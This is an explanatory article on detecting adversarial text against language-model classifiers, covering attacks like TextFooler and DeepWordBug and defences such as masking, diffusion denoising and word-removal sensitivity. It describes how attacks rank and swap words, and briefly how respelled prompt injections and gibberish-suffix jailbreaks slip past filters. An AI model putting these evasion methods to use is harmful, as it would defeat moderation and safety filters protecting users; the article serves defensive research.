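# Detecting adversarial text by denoising and ensembles, and what ensembles cost in interpretability

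## What adversarial text is and how detectors are scored

Adversarial text is writing that someone has altered, often by only a few words or characters, so that a language model gives a wrong output but a human reader still understands it the same way. Spammers can use it, as can sellers of fake reviews and people who want to get abusive messages past a moderation system. Some defences rewrite the input to remove whatever the attacker changed. Others measure how much small edits change the model's prediction, or compare the predictions of several models or several runs of one model. Several models or runs that jointly produce one verdict form an ensemble, and it can be hard to say why an ensemble flagged a text.

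A text classifier is a model that sorts text into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and not spam, or positive and negative reviews. It computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest one. Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, give the example of a film review that includes the phrases "worst trash I have ever seen" and "a sick joke". The classifier's logit for "negative" is 3.44 and its logit for "positive" is −3.46, so it correctly predicts a negative review by a wide margin. Replacing "worst" with "tough" and "sick" with "silly" changes the logits to −1.85 and 2.17. The classifier now predicts a positive review, though few readers would consider the changed review positive.

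Changing one word can be enough to flip a classifier's prediction. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the review "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", for which the prediction flips from negative to positive when "film" becomes "films". The target classifier (the model the attacker wants to fool) was a version of BERT, a language model from 2018 that is a common target in this literature.

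Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, write the definition out. Let $F$ be the target classifier, $F^*$ an ideal judge who always gives the right label, $x$ the original text and $x_{\text{adv}}$ the altered one. The attack succeeds if

$$F^*(x) = F(x) \neq F(x_{\text{adv}})$$

and if the pair also passes a set of constraints, each of which checks that the two texts are alike in some respect. The formula requires that the classifier was right before the edit and changes its answer after it. The constraints have to guarantee that the meaning stayed put, and most of the trouble is there.

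### Letters, words and sentences

Character-level attacks misspell words to mislead a classifier. DeepWordBug, introduced in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018), finds the words that matter most to the prediction and swaps, substitutes, deletes or inserts a letter in each, so that "heart" becomes "herat". A reader easily corrects the typo, but a classifier with a fixed dictionary treats "herat" as an unknown word and loses the evidence that "heart" carried. Mosca and colleagues note that spell checkers are a good defence against such attacks. Attackers also can't keep adding typos, because the text eventually becomes unreadable.

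Word-level attacks replace words with other correctly spelled words, so a spell checker doesn't catch them. The standard one is TextFooler, introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019). It ranks words by how far the score for the correct class falls when each is deleted. Starting with the most important word, it tries up to 50 near-synonyms for each, keeping only those that have the same part of speech and leave the whole sentence similar enough by an automatic measure, until the label changes. On IMDb film reviews, it cut BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing about 6% of the words. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) ranks words in much the same way but uses a second copy of BERT to propose replacements that fit the context. It cut accuracy to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of the words, and needed 454 queries per review compared with TextFooler's 1,134.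 Li and colleagues acknowledge that the proposed replacements are sometimes antonyms. Tests of detectors also often use two other word-level attacks, PWWS, which takes synonyms from the WordNet dictionary, and BAE, which uses a language model to propose replacements, as BERT-Attack does.

Sentence-level attacks use a translation-like system to paraphrase the whole sentence, so the new text may share few words with the old one. There is little evidence on how well detectors catch these attacks. Yoo and colleagues tested their detector on word substitutions and misspellings, Mosca and colleagues tested theirs on word substitutions, and Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, used TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug. None of the three studies included a paraphrase attack.

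A jailbreak prompt differs from adversarial text in that it tries to make a text-generating model produce output its makers have forbidden, rather than make a classifier assign the wrong label. It also need not be a disguised version of an innocent text. The search methods still overlap. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) places synonym substitution beside automated jailbreaks that swap one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many systems also use a classifier as a filter in front of a language model to block jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are planted instructions meant to override the system's own. An attacker who respells such an instruction until the filter passes it has written adversarial text against the filter. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for injection filters, tests this with digits in place of letters,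 look-alike characters and invisible characters. It counts an attack as successful once it gets through the filter, whatever the model behind the filter then does.

### When two texts mean the same

Research on adversarial examples began with images, and the original definition does not carry over to text. An image is a list of numbers, so an attacker can change every pixel by an amount too small to see, and a standard distance between the original and altered images measures the change. Gao and colleagues point out that nobody can add 0.01 to a word, so they use edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one text into the other. Edit distance suits typos but is a poor guide to meaning, since "summer" and "winter" are only a few letters apart.

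Any edit to a text is therefore visible, and the question is whether it matters. Morris and colleagues propose four kinds of constraint on the edited text: it should keep the original's meaning, stay grammatical, overlap with the original in its characters, and not make a reader suspect tampering. Which constraints apply depends on the attacker's situation. For example, a plagiarist needs good grammar, but someone sharing an illegal document may not care if it looks altered.

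Studies disagree on how well the standard attacks meet these conditions. Jin and colleagues asked human judges whether TextFooler's output was similar, ambiguous or dissimilar to the original, and the average score on film reviews was 0.91 out of 1. Judges also gave original and altered reviews the same label 92% of the time. Morris and colleagues argue that people may call two sentences "similar" merely because most of the words match, so they asked instead whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. TextFooler averaged 3.28, below the 4 ("agree") that they consider the minimum. In one failure, a "riveting" film became a "baffling" one. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) reports that four widely used methods also produce many replacements that are ungrammatical or change the meaning.

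Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search but tightened its similarity thresholds and added a grammar checker, and the success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Yoo and colleagues later ran both versions against BERT. The original succeeded on 99% of IMDb reviews and the strict one on 11%; on AG News, a set of news items sorted by topic, the figures were 81% and 5%. Tuck and Verma write that attacks often succeed more than 90% of the time while preserving meaning. That success rate is right for the loose attacks, but it is doubtful that they preserve meaning. Much of the adversarial text in published tests would not strictly count as adversarial, because a careful reader would say that it means something different from the original text.

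### What a defence can do, and what the attacker knows

A defence can clean the input, rewriting every text before the classifier sees it, without ever deciding whether anyone tampered with it. It can flag the input, which is the job of a detector. Or it can flag the input and then restore the label the text would have had before the attack. (Developers can also retrain the classifier on attacked texts, but Yoo and colleagues note that this usually costs accuracy on normal ones.)

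Whether to discard adversarial text depends on what the output is for. Yoo and colleagues make a case for flagging and discarding it. If a company classifies reviews to learn what its customers think, an attacker's review is worthless even with the correct label, because the company can't learn anything about its customers from it. A moderation system, however, has to decide about each message, and it can't avoid that decision by discarding the message.

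The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the type of defence. A static attack targets the classifier and ignores the defence. TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug are static in their usual form, because they query only the classifier and stop as soon as its label changes. A detector-aware attack, which the literature calls adaptive, uses knowledge of the detector or access to it to search for a text that fools both the classifier and the detector. This distinction is separate from the one between black-box attackers, who can only send queries, and white-box attackers, who can inspect the model's parameters, since an attacker may have full knowledge of the classifier without knowing anything about the detector.

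Static results are best read as an upper limit on a detector's performance, since an attacker who knows about the detector can always use the static attack if nothing works better. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, advise researchers to assume an adaptive adversary in most cases. They reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that more than half used a threat model that was at least partly inappropriate. The problem persists in evaluations of a related kind of detector, which reads the record of an AI agent's actions rather than a single text. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven such evaluations and found that only one had tried adaptive attackers.

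### The scores

At a given threshold, a detector's recall is the share of attacked texts it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of untouched texts it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate (AUC) summarizes this trade-off, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing and 1 perfect.

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in one number, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only if both are high.

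Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. For attacks on a classifier, researchers usually count only the texts it originally labelled correctly. In the IMDb test by Yoo and colleagues, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 91.9% to 0.6%, so it flipped about 99% of the correct answers. Restored accuracy, used for defences that repair text, is the share of attacked texts that are labelled correctly after the repair. It should be reported with the accuracy on unaltered texts, because a defence that rewrites aggressively can undo attacks but also cause errors on ordinary texts.

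### Why rare attacks change the picture

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are attacks. A detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate catches 900 of the attacks, but it also wrongly flags 49,950 of the 999,000 untouched messages. Fewer than 2% of its 50,850 flags are therefore correct.

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of attacks in the traffic and $\text{FPR}$ the false positive rate,

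$$P = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

Recall and the false positive rate do not depend on $\pi$, so the detector can stay exactly the same while its precision collapses:

| Share of attacks | True flags per million | False flags per million | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 25,000 | 94.7% | 0.92 |
| 10% | 90,000 | 45,000 | 66.7% | 0.77 |
| 1% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15.4% | 0.26 |
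| 0.1% | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% | 0.03 |

The 0.1% is an assumption, and the real share will vary by service. Most published tests resemble the top row. Yoo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of attacked and clean texts, and Mosca and colleagues used balanced test sets. Tuck and Verma also built balanced data, and they left out every attack that had failed to fool the classifier. Yoo and colleagues fixed their false positive rate at 10%, which would mean 99,900 false alarms on the million messages above.

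They also showed how much a balanced test set inflates F1. In one setting with roughly one attack per nine clean texts, their detector's F1 fell from 95.0 to 73.7 (out of 100), while its AUC hardly moved, from 98.7 to 98.6. Shire and Kim extended the calculation to rarer attacks for one of their injection filters. Its precision was 0.893 when one prompt in ten was an attack, 0.431 at one in a hundred and 0.070 at one in a thousand. Those figures imply a recall about 75 times the false positive rate, compared with 18 times in the worked example, so even a much more selective detector raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare.

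Stefan Axelsson described the base-rate fallacy in intrusion detection in 2000, but developers can still overlook it. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious computer commands that produced far more false alarms on a live stream of commands than its developers had expected. They later traced the excess to the base rate.

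The false positive rate also depends on which untouched texts a detector receives. Shire and Kim report a filter that had an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data but blocked about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security-related subjects. They chose those prompts as a stress test, so the figure doesn't estimate the rate for everyday traffic, but a service for security engineers would receive many similar prompts.

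The harm from a false alarm depends on what is done with the flagged text. A company that discards 5% of its genuine reviews loses little, as long as they are not all of one kind. If the system restores labels, a false flag does harm only when the "restored" label is wrong. A filter that blocks 49,950 legitimate messages to stop 900 attacks is much harder to justify, and sending the flagged messages to human reviewers would mean about 55 wasted checks for every attack found. For half of the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

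## Cleaning the input before it is classified

Denoising means rewriting a text, or the classifier's internal representation of it, to remove what an attacker changed. Let $D$ be the cleaner, and let $F$, $x$ and $x_{\text{adv}}$ be the classifier, the original text and the altered text as before. A perfect cleaner would satisfy

$$F(D(x_{\text{adv}})) = F(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad F(D(x)) = F(x).$$

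After $D$ cleans the input, an attacked text should get its original label back and an untouched text should keep its label. $D$ doesn't have to recover the original wording. If an attacker changes "worst" to "tough", $D$ can change it to "awful", as long as the classifier then gives the original label.

A cleaner can fail on either condition. It can leave the attacked text with the wrong label, because it overlooked the altered words or replaced them badly. It can also damage an honest text and cause an error that the classifier would not have made alone. Since attacks are usually rare, even slight damage to honest texts adds up. If $\pi$ is the share of attacks in the traffic, $g$ the accuracy gained on attacked texts and $c$ the accuracy lost on honest ones, the cleaner raises overall accuracy only if

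$$\pi g > (1-\pi)\,c.$$

With 0.1% attacks and a gain of 70 percentage points, the loss on honest texts has to stay below 0.07 points. Most published tests can't measure a loss that small, since a single extra error in 1,000 texts is already 0.1 points. (A service that minds a missed attack more than an ordinary error can accept a larger loss.)

### Spelling correction

The simplest cleaner is a spelling corrector, which replaces each word missing from its dictionary with a similar one that is listed. In *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019) tested one on IMDb and on SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews. For each text they made 50 altered versions and kept one that flipped BERT's label, if any did. This attack is much weaker than TextFooler, and BERT still labelled 86% of the attacked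 IMDb reviews correctly.

On SST-2, inserted letters cut BERT's accuracy from 92.3% to 65.0%, and the corrector brought it back to 90.8%. When the attack replaced a word with another random word, the corrector raised accuracy only from 53.9% to 59.9%. A dictionary lookup alone would miss typos that are also real words, such as "best" turned into "beast" by an extra letter or into "bets" by a swap.

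The corrector did worse on long texts. It found 94% of the words with inserted letters on both datasets, but only 4% of its corrections on IMDb were of attacked words, compared with about half on SST-2. The base-rate problem applies to words as well as messages, because a review of 262 words contains many names and odd spellings that no attacker put there. Accuracy on unattacked IMDb reviews fell by 2.4 points, from 94.3% to 91.9%, while accuracy on attacked ones rose by only 2.1. By the inequality above, this corrector would lower overall accuracy unless more than half of all reviews were attacked.

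### Finding the suspicious words first

Zhou and colleagues propose a more selective cleaner called DISP. A BERT model first uses context to classify each word as altered or untouched. They train it on texts they have altered themselves, making new alterations in every round. DISP then hides each suspicious word, and a second BERT model uses the two words on either side to predict an embedding (a list of 300 numbers that represents a word's meaning) for the gap. DISP fills the gap with the word whose embedding is nearest to the prediction.

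On SST-2, DISP raised accuracy under attack from 63.5% to 80.8%, averaged over five kinds of attack, without lowering accuracy on unattacked text. In one sentence it replaced "orignal" with "imaginative", and the classifier still gave the right label. But it also replaced the last word of "My reaction in a word: disapponitment" with "that", and the classifier labeled the review positive. The reaction can't be inferred from the other words, and a spelling corrector would probably have done better. Running the corrector before DISP raised accuracy on SST-2 to 85.0%, but on IMDb the combination did worse than DISP alone.

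Zhou and colleagues also measured how well DISP would do if it restored the right word wherever it suspected an alteration. Accuracy on SST-2 rose only to 84.3%. DISP's accuracy under attack is 11.5 points lower than its accuracy on unaltered text. Overlooked words account for about 8 of those points and bad replacements for about 3.5, so finding the altered words is harder than restoring them.

### Comparing the prediction before and after

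Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions (FGWS), which Maximilian Mozes and colleagues published in 2021, uses a simple clue. People mostly write common words, so an attacker who needs a synonym often has to take a rarer one. FGWS replaces each rare word in the input with a more common synonym, where it has one, and runs the classifier on both versions. If $y$ is the label predicted for the input $x$, $x'$ is the version with common words and $p_y$ is the probability the classifier gives to $y$, FGWS flags the text when

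$$p_y(x) - p_y(x') > \gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ is a threshold that the developer sets by trying out the method on untouched texts.

A word's rarity is a good clue that an attacker has altered it. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use this clue in their own cleaning method, described in *Defensive Dual Masking for Robust Adversarial Defense*. The 20% of words in each text that were rarest in the training data included 92% of the words TextFooler had altered in AG News texts and 69% of those in SST-2. Picking words at random would have found about 20%.

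The before-and-after comparison comes from image recognition. In 2017 Weilin Xu, David Evans and Yanjun Qi proposed feature squeezing, which reduces the number of colours in an image or blurs it slightly. It then runs the classifier on the original and the altered image, and flags the image if the predictions differ too much. Reducing the colours often removes the tiny pixel changes that an attack relies on, but a photograph of a dog still looks like a dog.

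Any cleaner can become a detector in this way. Let $p(x)$ be the list of probabilities the classifier gives to all the classes. The detector computes

$$s(x) = \lVert p(x) - p(D(x)) \rVert_1,$$

the sum of the absolute differences, and flags the text if $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold. Take the film review in which "worst" became "tough" and "sick" became "silly". The logits −1.85 and 2.17 correspond to a probability of 0.98 for "positive". If the cleaner undoes both changes, that probability drops to 0.001, so $s(x)$ is close to its maximum of 2.

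A mediocre cleaner can still make a decent detector, because unnecessary corrections do no harm if they barely change the prediction. False alarms are most likely on texts the classifier was already unsure about, since a small edit can greatly change a probability of 0.5. The detector also misses every attack that the cleaner fails to undo.

### Masking words

BERT's developers trained it to predict words hidden behind a mask symbol. A cleaner can therefore mask part of a text and have BERT refill it, without knowing which words are suspicious. *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes such a method and reports that refilling a text once is not enough for a good defence.

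*MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) makes 11 copies of the input and masks a random 30% of the words in each. It fills the gaps using a version of BERT trained further on text from the same dataset. The classifier then labels all 11 copies, and a vote decides the final label. MaskPure does this to every input, whether or not it looks suspicious.

Random masking rarely removes the whole attack. In the attacked AG News texts that Yang and colleagues examined, TextFooler had altered between seven and eight words out of about 43. If MaskPure masks 30% of such a text, each masked copy loses two or three of the altered words on average. Removing those few can be enough to restore the correct label, because TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes and so tends to leave the text just past the decision boundary.

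Gietz and Kalita ran their attacks against the defended system, so the attacker could see how MaskPure responded to each trial edit. On 1,000 AG News texts, TextFooler cut accuracy from 95.9% to 16.5% without the defence. With it, accuracy under attack depended heavily on what the system returned:

| Output of the vote | Example with 4 of 5 copies agreeing | Accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
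| Average of the copies' scores | 0.73 and 0.27 | 53.5% |
| Share of votes | 0.8 and 0.2 | 69.3% |
| Winner only | 1 and 0 | 84.0% |

The methods in the last two rows always pick the same class from the same votes, so the difference of almost 15 points between them comes from hiding the margin, not from better cleaning. TextFooler ranks words by how much the score changes when each one is deleted. If the score is always 1 or 0, deleting a word usually doesn't change it. Gietz and Kalita acknowledge that such outputs "trick" the usual search and that testing them properly will require attacks designed to resist voting. A service that returns only a label already has this protection.

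On unaltered text, accuracy fell only slightly, from 95.9% to 95.6%. On IMDb, MaskPure raised accuracy under the same attack from 0.9% to 64.0%, but this was measured on only 100 reviews, so the figure could easily be off by several points. Gietz and Kalita also prove that changing up to a certain number of words cannot alter the classification. That number is small, with a reported median for AG News of one word with 30% masking and two words with 60%. The method also has to run the classifier 11 times, once for each copy, in addition to refilling the masked words.

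Yang and colleagues' method, Defensive Dual Masking, replaces the rarest 20% of the words in the input with mask symbols and doesn't refill them. To prepare the classifier for these symbols, they train it on texts with extra mask symbols at the start, equal in number to 20% of the text's length. The method makes no copies of the input, so the classifier runs only once per input.

Their tests suggest that leaving gaps empty works better only after the classifier has had the special training. Under TextFooler on AG News, a classifier with ordinary training scored 46.2% with empty gaps and 57.5% with refilled ones. After the special training, it scored 82.3% with empty gaps and 71.0% with refilled ones. Plausible words help a classifier that has never seen gaps, but once it has learned to ignore them, BERT's wrong guesses do more harm than the gaps. Empty gaps were also better after the special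 training on the other three datasets, though on one of them by only two points.

Yang and colleagues call the added inference time minimal, but in their measurements it nearly doubles the total on SST-2 and IMDb. The search for rare words adds 0.83 seconds to the 0.87 seconds that classification takes on SST-2, and 4.95 seconds to the 5.86 seconds it takes on IMDb. On AG News, inference takes about 38% longer and training about 11% longer.

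A better way of finding suspicious words would make the defence more accurate. Replacing the word-frequency detector with one based on a language model raised accuracy under TextFooler from 82.3% to 88.7% on AG News and from 76.3% to 86.5% on IMDb. Masking more than 30% of the words made results worse. The defence is weaker against SemAttack, which must keep the edited sentence very similar to the original. Average accuracy over the four datasets was 61.7% under SemAttack and 69.3% under TextFooler.

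### Denoising the hidden states

A cleaner can also work on the numbers the classifier computes from the words, rather than on the words themselves. BERT turns a text into hidden states, a list of several hundred numbers for each word, and a small final layer predicts the label from them. *DiffuseDef* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adds a denoiser that cleans the hidden states before they reach that layer. The denoiser is a diffusion model, a type best known for generating images, and it learns to remove random noise step by step. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) lists only three such defences for text classifiers.

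In training, Li, Zhou and colleagues take the hidden states $h$ of an ordinary text and mix in random noise $\epsilon$:

$$h_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,h + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon.$$

The number $\bar{\alpha}_t$ shrinks as the step $t$ grows, so later steps are noisier. The denoiser takes $h_t$ and $t$ as input and learns to predict $\epsilon$. To classify a text, DiffuseDef makes ten copies of the text's hidden states and adds a little noise to each. It removes predicted noise from each copy in five steps, averages the results and passes the average to the final layer.

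The denoiser is not trained on attacked text, but pulling hidden states towards those of ordinary text is meant to undo part of an attack's effect as well. Denoising reduced the average distance between the hidden states of an attacked text and those of its original by only about 15%, from 12.53 to 10.66.

Even so, the system greatly improved accuracy under attack. Li, Zhou and colleagues started with a BERT classifier that had already been trained on deliberately disturbed inputs, a method called adversarial training. That classifier scored 54.7% on AG News under TextFooler. Adding noisy copies without the denoiser gave 57.1%, and denoising without the averaging gave 64.2%. The full system scored 84.5%, a gain far larger than those two combined. The random noise also makes it harder for the attack to find which words matter, and TextFooler needed about twice as many queries as it did against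 the adversarially trained classifier. Some of the gain may therefore come, again, from disrupting the attack's search.

The table gives accuracy in percent for Dual Masking and DiffuseDef, with ordinary BERT as the undefended classifier. MR is another set of film review sentences. In QNLI, the classifier predicts whether a sentence answers a question.

| Defence | Dataset | Honest text, without → with | TextFooler, without → with | BERT-Attack, without → with |
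|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual Masking | SST-2 | 91.6 → 91.9 | 4.6 → 63.3 | 5.1 → 70.3 |
| Dual Masking | AG News | 92.8 → 92.8 | 19.1 → 82.3 | 27.2 → 83.6 |
| Dual Masking | IMDb | 91.4 → 91.9 | 10.3 → 76.3 | 5.8 → 79.6 |
| Dual Masking | MR | 85.7 → 86.0 | 6.5 → 55.2 | 8.7 → 62.6 |
| DiffuseDef | AG News | 94.4 → 94.8 | 10.2 → 84.5 | 27.1 → 84.6 |
| DiffuseDef | IMDb | 93.3 → 94.4 | 7.7 → 82.1 | 10.5 → 84.0 |
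| DiffuseDef | QNLI | 90.8 → 90.3 | 21.5 → 66.7 | 13.3 → 64.4 |

Neither defence lowers accuracy much on unaltered text. DiffuseDef does well partly because the adversarial training had already raised accuracy on unaltered AG News and IMDb texts. Compared with the classifiers it builds on, DiffuseDef changes accuracy by between +0.1 and −1.0 points, depending on the dataset and the type of adversarial training.

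The table can't show which of the two is better, because test conditions differ too much between papers. Both papers also report results for ATINTER, a language model trained to rewrite attacked texts, on AG News under BERT-Attack. It scored 81.0% in the tests by Li, Zhou and colleagues and 22.9% in those by Yang and colleagues.

DiffuseDef needs 267 billion arithmetic operations for a text of 256 tokens, compared with 46 billion for BERT alone and 459 billion for running the whole classifier on ten copies. With a single denoising step, it needs 96 billion. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that the number of steps hardly matters as long as the system averages over copies, so a single step is probably the sensible choice.

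### Repair by counter-attack

If an attack leaves a text just over the classifier's decision boundary, another small edit might push it back. Yang and Li (2023), in *The Best Defense is Attack*, build a defence called RAPID on this idea. They train a detector together with the classifier, on texts attacked with TextFooler, PWWS and BAE. When the detector flags a text, RAPID uses PWWS to change words until the label flips again. It does this three times and keeps the label of the version whose hidden states are most like those of the other two. Texts that the detector doesn't flag go through unchanged.

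RAPID repaired over 99% of the attacked texts it had correctly flagged in the Amazon reviews dataset. Repair is easy there once an attack is detected, because the dataset has only two labels and any edit that flips the wrong one produces the right one. The results on datasets with more classes are more informative. RAPID repaired 96% of the flagged texts on AG News (four classes) and 92% to 96% on Yahoo! (ten classes).

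The counter-attack also tries to flip the labels of unaltered texts that the detector flags by mistake, even though those labels were probably correct. Yang and Li put the false positive rate at about 2% and consider the harm very slight. In the earlier example of a million messages, however, RAPID would try to flip the labels of about 20,000 unaltered messages to repair at most 1,000 attacked ones.

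Yang and Li also ran DISP and FGWS on the same attacks. On SST-2 under TextFooler, accuracy was 16.2% with no defence, 37.2% with DISP, 41.5% with FGWS and 89.7% with RAPID. DISP's own paper reported 80.8%, but against the gentler attack. RAPID had an advantage because its detector was trained on TextFooler's output. Against CLARE, which was not in its training, RAPID detected only 60% to 65% of the attacked texts, and accuracy after repair was 65.3% on SST-2. It did much better against three other attacks it had not been trained on, with 82% to 88% on SST-2.

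Each repair takes about half as much computation as an attack, according to Yang and Li. An attack can take hundreds of queries, so this is a lot of computation for a single text, but RAPID repairs only the texts it flags.

### Rewriting with a large language model

Large language models can find the altered words or write the clean version. Yang and colleagues used a prompt with worked examples to have GPT-3.5 mask the words it judged suspicious and then classify the result. On 100 AG News texts attacked with TextFooler, accuracy rose from 70.9% to 89.9%. On IMDb it rose only from 91.4% to 92.9%, because GPT-3.5 already classified most of the attacked reviews correctly without masking. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and current models may need less help. Large language models also need far more computation than the classifiers they would protect. Even Llama 3 8B, a small model that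 Yang and colleagues also tested, has about 70 times as many parameters as BERT.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) applies random corruption and repair to jailbreak prompts. Its method, DiffTextPure, randomly alters the words of a prompt and has a model reconstruct the text. If $z$ is the corrupted prompt, an ideal reconstruction follows Bayes' rule,

$$p(x_0 \mid z) \propto p_\theta(x_0)\,p(z \mid x_0),$$

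so a candidate text $x_0$ is likely if it is the kind of thing people write and could plausibly have turned into $z$. Many automated jailbreaks append a string of gibberish to a harmful request. The request is ordinary language and tends to survive the process, but the gibberish is so improbable that the model rarely restores it. In one example only a plain request for a death threat remained, which a safety filter would have a better chance of recognizing. The same reasoning suggests that the method is weaker against a fluent paraphrase, which is itself a probable text.

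A cleaner can edit program code more freely than ordinary prose, because consistent renaming doesn't change what a program does and few edits to prose are as safe. The cleaner can therefore rename everything in the code without first finding out what the attacker touched. *Evaluate-and-Purify* (2025) gives the example of a function whose attacked version has the meaningless name "f256", which misled a model that summarizes code. After a large language model renamed the function "calculateFloat" and gave its variables descriptive names too, the summary became accurate again.

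*ExplainableGuard* (2025) uses a language model to clean a text and explain each change. It reports far fewer successful attacks, with cleaned texts that stay similar to the originals. In one example the model harmlessly corrected "gurl" to "girl". In another it treated the word "hate" in a text's last sentence as an attacker's substitution meant to invert the sentiment. The second example shows the risk of cleaning, because people do write mostly favourable reviews that end with something they hate. A cleaner that treats the complaint as tampering would delete the reviewer's actual opinion.

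## Detecting attacks by how strongly a prediction depends on single words

A cleaner has to replace suspicious words, and a bad replacement can change what the author meant. A detector can avoid this by removing one word at a time and measuring how much the classifier's response changes. This change is called perturbation sensitivity.

These detectors assume that an attack's success depends on a few words. A negative film review usually contains more than one complaint, so a classifier can still label it negative after any one of them is removed. An attacker who changes as few words as possible makes the wrong label depend on those few. Removing one of them should therefore change the classifier's output more than removing a word from an unaltered text does.

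### Removing words one at a time

Mosca and colleagues turn this idea into a score called Word-level Differential Reaction (WDR). Let $y^*$ be the class the classifier predicts for the full text $x$, let $x_{\setminus i}$ be the text with an unknown-word symbol in place of the $i$-th word, and let $f_y$ be the logit for class $y$. The score for that word is

$$\text{WDR}_i = f_{y^*}(x_{\setminus i}) - \max_{y \neq y^*} f_y(x_{\setminus i}).$$

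This is the lead that the original prediction still has over its closest rival once the word is gone. A negative score means that removing the word flips the label. The film review in which "worst" became "tough" and "sick" became "silly" gives these scores:

| Word removed | Honest review | Attacked review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| "worst" / "tough" | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| "sick" / "silly" | 6.76 | −2.75 |
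| "absolutely" | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| "realized" | 6.89 | 2.43 |

"Worst" is the most important word in the unattacked review, but the classifier still predicts "negative" by a wide margin without it. In the attacked review, removing either planted word restores the correct label. This is expected when an attack stops as soon as the label changes, because it makes few more replacements than it needs.

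The detector takes the scores of all the words in a text, sorted by size, without the words themselves. This list doesn't depend on the subject of the text or the number of classes, so a detector trained on one dataset can run on another. Mosca and colleagues used XGBoost, a standard method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Their detector has 29 trees, each at most three decisions deep, and they trained it on 1,500 unattacked and 1,500 attacked IMDb reviews.

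In a first comparison, XGBoost had an F1 of 92.4 (out of 100), a simpler support vector machine had 92.0, and a small neural network had 90.4. The choice of detector therefore hardly matters, and most of the information must be in the scores. Averaged over 30 splits of the training data, the XGBoost detector had an F1 of 92.1 on IMDb reviews attacked with PWWS. Without retraining, it had 94.2 against TextFooler on the same dataset, 88.0 against BAE, and 93.1 against PWWS on AG News. FGWS, which looks for rare words, had only 65.6 against BAE, whose replacements need not be rare.

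The method works much worse on short texts. On Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short film reviews, F1 was between 68 and 76, depending on the attack and the training data. A short review may contain only one or two words that express an opinion, so removing an original word can change the prediction as much as removing one planted by an attacker. The detector still caught most attacks but raised many false alarms. Against PWWS attacks, with IMDb as the training data, it had an F1 of 74.1 and a recall of 85.1%, which implies that it flagged more than a third of the unaltered reviews.

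False alarms are a problem on long reviews too. On IMDb, the detector caught 95.2% of attacks and flagged 10.5% of unaltered reviews. With a lower threshold, it caught 98.4% and flagged 17.7%. Mosca and colleagues suggest the lower threshold for uses where a missed attack would be disastrous, especially if attacks are rare and false alarms do little harm. However, among a million messages, 1,000 of them attacks, the lower threshold would catch 32 more attacks and raise about 72,000 more false alarms.

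WDR also runs the classifier once on the original text and once more for each word, so a 262-word review takes 263 runs. Mosca and colleagues did not test it on misspellings, although they expect the same reasoning to apply to some extent.

### Measuring the shift inside the model

Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS), which Tuck and Verma presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, removes only the words that matter most and uses the classifier's hidden states instead of its logits.

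GPS first ranks the words. Let $\ell(x) = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the predicted class. This is the loss, which is small when the classifier is confident. The importance of word $k$ is

$$\alpha_k = \sum_{j \in S_k} \lVert \nabla_{v_j}\, \ell(x) \rVert_2,$$

where $S_k$ is the set of tokens that make up the word and $v_j$ is the list of numbers that represents token $j$ at the model's input. The gradient $\nabla_{v_j}\,\ell$ measures how quickly the loss changes when those numbers change, so a word scores highly if a slight change to it would affect the prediction a lot.

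GPS then masks the 20 highest-ranked words, one at a time. It averages the hidden states in the model's last layer to get a single representation $h$ of the whole text, and computes the cosine distance between the representations before and after masking:

$$s_k = 1 - \frac{h(x)\cdot h(x_{\setminus k})}{\lVert h(x)\rVert\,\lVert h(x_{\setminus k})\rVert}.$$

The distance is 0 if masking the word leaves the direction of $h$ unchanged, and it grows as the two directions diverge.

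Finally, GPS lists $s_k$ and $\alpha_k$ for each word in the order of the text, with zeros for the words it didn't mask. A small recurrent neural network processes this list in both directions and classifies the text as an attack or not. Unlike WDR's sorted list, this list keeps the position of each sensitive word.

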